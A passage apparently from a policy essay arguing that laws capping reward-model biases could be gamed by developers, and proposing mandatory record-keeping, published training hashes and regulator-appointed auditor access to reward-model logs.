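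A fixed legal test could also do harm. If a law limited how strongly reward models could favor long answers, developers would tune their models to meet the limit. Lamparth and colleagues showed that a repair can pass such a test and still make the trained chatbot worse. Reward signals also change quickly. If a developer updated its reward model every week, as Anthropic once did, an annual test of the current version would cover about one version in 52.

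Testing a finished model can't show why it misbehaves, or whether the fault will return when the developer uses the same graders for the next model. Some people would still have regulators test only finished models, because those are what affect the public. Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini gives them some support, since reinforcement learning seemed to change the models' behaviour only slightly.

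These objections apply much more strongly to a legal standard for what a reward signal may favour than to a duty to keep records and allow inspection. A law could require the largest developers to list their reward components, publish hashes during training, keep the logs for several years, and answer a set number of queries from auditors appointed by a regulator. It wouldn't need to define a good reward model. Inspection would still put trade secrets at risk, particularly if several governments each demanded access, but Illinois's on-premises reviews and limits on copying could contain much of that risk. Keeping records matters most, because no later law can recover logs that a developer has deleted.
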